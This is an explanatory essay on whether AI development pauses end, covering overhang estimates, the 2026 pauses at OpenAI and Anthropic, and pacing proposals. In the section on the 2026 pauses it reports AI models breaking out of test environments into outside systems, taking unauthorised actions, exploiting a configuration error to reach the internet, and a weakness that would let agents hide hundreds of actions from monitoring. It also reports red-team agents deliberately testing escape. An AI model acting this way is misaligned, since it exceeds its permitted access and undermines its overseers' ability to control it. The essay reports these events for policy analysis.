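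### Whether a temporary pause would stay temporary

Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that a temporary pause on AI would be extended by default. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no predictable end date. Governments might ban it by law, regulate it so strictly that nobody could build it, or keep extending a short pause. His example is Germany, which announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Its oldest reactors never restarted, and the last of the others closed in 2023.

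Barnett expects the same with AI because no existing method can prove that a system isn't hiding its intentions, even from people who examine it closely. If companies have to prove their systems safe before they resume, he doubts that they could do so in six months, or even in decades. A government that had found the work too dangerous at the start would therefore have little reason to change its mind when the term ran out.

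That argument is strong against end conditions that resemble proof, such as safety beyond a reasonable doubt or a consensus of scientists. It has much less force against a condition that people can meet by writing rules or taking precautions, which is how the pauses on recombinant DNA and bird flu research ended. Germany is also a weaker precedent than it looks, because a 2002 law had already committed the country to closing its reactors. Parliament had postponed the closures only months before Fukushima, so the moratorium began a return to the older policy.

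One reply to Barnett is that too much money depends on AI for anyone to forget the review date. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, profit and resistance from President Trump as obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. The same forces would push a government to end a halt.

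But Barnett was asking what would happen if a halt began. A government that imposed one would already have overridden those interests and could do so again. The strength of those interests today is better evidence about whether a halt will happen than about how long it would last.

Barnett's other main objection is that a long pause would be extremely hard to enforce, because training keeps getting cheaper. He argued that even if a ban on AI chips raised their price roughly tenfold, ordinary progress in hardware might cancel out the increase within a decade. He concluded that maintaining a pause for more than a few decades would probably require a global police state. If both objections are right, a pause would continue after it had served its purpose, then end when somebody violated it.

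### Overhang

Chips and algorithms can keep improving during a halt on large training runs, so AI may advance suddenly once the halt ends. People who study AI call this unused progress an overhang.

The table gives a rough idea of its size by showing how many times as much effective training the same budget would buy on the day the pause ends. Barnett says that the price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945, and the table uses two and a half years. He also cites an estimate by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that better algorithms halve the computation needed for image recognition about every nine months.

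| Length of halt | If only chips improve | If chips and algorithms improve |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.1 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | 1.3 times | 3.3 times |
| 2 years | 1.7 times | 11 times |
| 5 years | 4 times | about 400 times |

The figures in the last column are probably too high for a real halt. The nine-month estimate is very uncertain and comes from one kind of AI, and researchers who couldn't train large models would find it harder to discover better ways of training them. Developers might also buy fewer chips if they weren't allowed to use them. Still, most of the overhang comes from algorithms, so a halt that lets algorithm research continue will end far more abruptly than one that restricts it. This is one reason Yudkowsky proposes lowering the ceiling over time.

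The danger of an overhang is that progress which would have come in many steps comes in one, and people lose the chance to learn from the systems in between. The overhang doesn't make AI more advanced than it would have been on the same date without a halt.

If a bigger jump is more dangerous, the risk of resuming can rise with the length of the pause. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and safety work reduces that risk by a tenth each year, as at the laboratory, but the overhang adds one percentage point for every year of waiting. The total risk then reaches its lowest point, 16.6%, after seven years and rises after that. If a year's delay is worthwhile only when it lowers the total risk by at least half a percentage point, the pause should last three years, instead of the fourteen it would last without the overhang.

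Barnett expects governments to do the opposite. They would foresee the jump, hesitate to resume, and extend the pause. The extension would make the jump bigger by the next time they met, which would give them a reason to extend the pause again.

Raising the limit gradually could avoid this. If the permitted scale of training doubled every three months, a 400-fold overhang would take a little over two years to release. But one authority would have to control the limit for everyone, because companies that had waited five years would be unlikely to scale up slowly if they were free to race.

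### The training pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's response. OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then let each kind of work resume once it judged that work safe. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it sought "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that the model would behave as intended. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra* the next month.

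Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she said that laboratories should give themselves "enough time" to reach reasonable safety standards, and that pacing AI isn't about a fixed delay.

Anthropic paused some of its own training that summer after its models had also taken unauthorised actions during tests. The pause lasted several weeks, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic built a system that blocks anything resembling an escape attempt and alerts a person. It had resumed most of the work by the start of September (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

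OpenAI paused again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time the company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, according to Arab News' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. It also said it expected to have to pause again.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, The Tribune reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

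The September pause is over, but OpenAI now trains its most capable models without internet access and will do so until it considers its safeguards adequate, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI has set no date for lifting this remaining restriction.

| What stopped | Stated condition for resuming | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
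| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models intended for release, summer | Safer research environments and wider monitoring | Two weeks |
| OpenAI: its largest planned run, summer | More evidence of alignment | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic: some training, summer | New safeguards | Several weeks |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models, September | Confidence in additional safeguards | 11 days |
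| Anthropic: early training of its next model, November | Better security and alignment | At least six weeks, still running in early December |

None of the pauses that have ended had drifted towards permanence, which is weak evidence against Barnett's view. Engineers could meet the condition for ending each one by fixing problems, without having to prove a model safe. But the companies could also end the pauses whenever they chose, and close competition gave them strong reason to resume, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what a government would do.

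The September pause also shows how hard it can be to know whether a halt has ended. The public heard about the pause around 25 September, and OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that training had resumed, so outsiders could still have thought the pause was on for the last three of those four weeks. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had meanwhile found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

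During the pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would become "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments about risk that engineers use in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee, but a safety case would at least give people outside the company a document they could reject.

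### Six weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November that the company had delayed the first and most expensive stage of training its next model until January, to improve the model's alignment and the security around it. No accident prompted the pause, and smaller experiments continued. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. UA.News reported that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

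*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. The post accepts that the company delayed something, because Anthropic had already told investors of a delay of more than a month in its October stock-market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. But the filing doesn't help anyone check when the pause ends.

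A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one stage of training and would have spent those weeks on the next stage anyway. Another replied that if the company were using the announcement as cover, an employee would probably expose it. Employees might expose a plainly fake pause, but they are less likely to expose one that ended a little too soon, because they could honestly disagree about whether security was good enough.

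### Buying a year or two

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,386 signatures. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for slowing the automation of AI research. They wanted the option to gain time later and didn't ask for a pause, so they had no need to say how one would end. One signatory, Shengjia Zhao, warned that a badly designed system could make things worse.

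Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for a slowdown that might give "an extra year or two". Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

A pause of a year or two would end whether or not any safety test had been passed, so whether it is long enough depends on how fast safety work goes. Over two years, a 20% risk would fall to about 16% if it shrank by a tenth each year, or to 5% if it halved each year. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligence safe. He thinks many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small. If the risk fell by a tenth each year, going from 20% to 1% would take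 about 28 years.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause on AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. He wants Congress to pass a law that slows development. The part of the law with the most precise end is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a much more capable new model to improve the next generation. The Japanese outlet Mynavi News (2026) reports that a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day version.

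Unlike most of the earlier proposals, this one specifies who decides whether the waiting period should continue and what happens if they don't act. If the agency does nothing, the wait ends, and researchers will have had time to study the new model. A new wait would follow every big advance. If a company now finishes such a model every four months, a 90-day wait would lengthen the gap to seven months at most, since staff could keep working with older models in the meantime. The weakness is that an official who feared blame for a disaster could extend the wait repeatedly.

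Amodei also wants the authorities to be able to block the training or release of a model whose safeguards don't match its abilities. The block would last until the company met the standard.

On the day of Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Laboratories would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that the two also warned that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control. If so, a laboratory would have to show more than perfect alignment before crossing a threshold.

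Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that bound all the relevant parties. If he would, Amodei's main objection is that rivals wouldn't stop. If he wouldn't, he must think the benefits of AI or the prospects for safety are good enough to go on regardless, and should defend that view. Mowshowitz also finds no explanation of how Amodei would discover that AI couldn't be built safely. This is a fair complaint about a promise to stop, because without a test nobody knows what would start or end the halt.

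None of this was law by early December. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies could afford its rules and small ones couldn't.

### Pausing now or later

Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Under this proposal, the United States would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race to superintelligence regardless. It would then go as slowly as it could without losing the race. This end condition is unusual because the pause would end after diplomacy failed, without anyone having found the work any safer. The American government would presumably judge whether the condition had been met, and people who wanted to resume would have a motive to declare that the talks had failed.

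Many people who favour a pause want it later. They argue that the most advanced systems are the most useful for safety research. The surgical pause and Bostrom's advice to stop once the system exists are based on the same idea. Some think political support for a pause can run out and is better saved for the moment of danger. Others say that models aren't dangerous yet, or that the public would turn against AI safety if a costly pause seemed pointless.

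In mid-2026 Katja Grace, who is known for her surveys of AI researchers, argued that these reasons for waiting are at most as strong as the reasons for pausing soon. In her view, nobody can stop an industry at a precisely chosen moment, so people who wait for the last safe day will probably miss it. Some models may already be somewhat dangerous, and they are improving so quickly that it will be very late by the time everyone is sure of the danger. She also rejected the idea that an early pause would use up limited support. She argued that a first pause would set up the procedures needed for a second, and would show the public, which dislikes AI but feels powerless, that institutions can control it.

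Her readers disagreed most about that last claim. One pointed to Covid restrictions, which gave their opponents time to organise and may have made similar measures harder to impose again. On this view, a first pause helps only if people agree afterwards that it worked. Another thought a poorly designed early pause could let China catch up and discredit the idea of pausing, and saw about even odds that an early pause would make a later one more likely.

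Readers also argued about how quickly a government could act. One thought the US government could get perhaps 80% of the way to a proper pause by ordering the big American laboratories to stop, and could work out the details later. Another expected an international agreement to need several rounds of negotiation and to take effect two years after the last one. Both could be right, since the first was describing one country's emergency order and the second a treaty. If governments order a halt first and negotiate afterwards, they will have to settle how it ends while it is in force.

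When a pause starts also affects how cautious people should be about ending it. If political support allows only one pause, people can't correct the mistake of resuming too soon, so they have more reason to wait another year. If Grace is right that a first pause makes the next one easier, they can resume with less confidence, because they could stop again if something went wrong. OpenAI did stop twice in three months, but both times only after its models had already got out.
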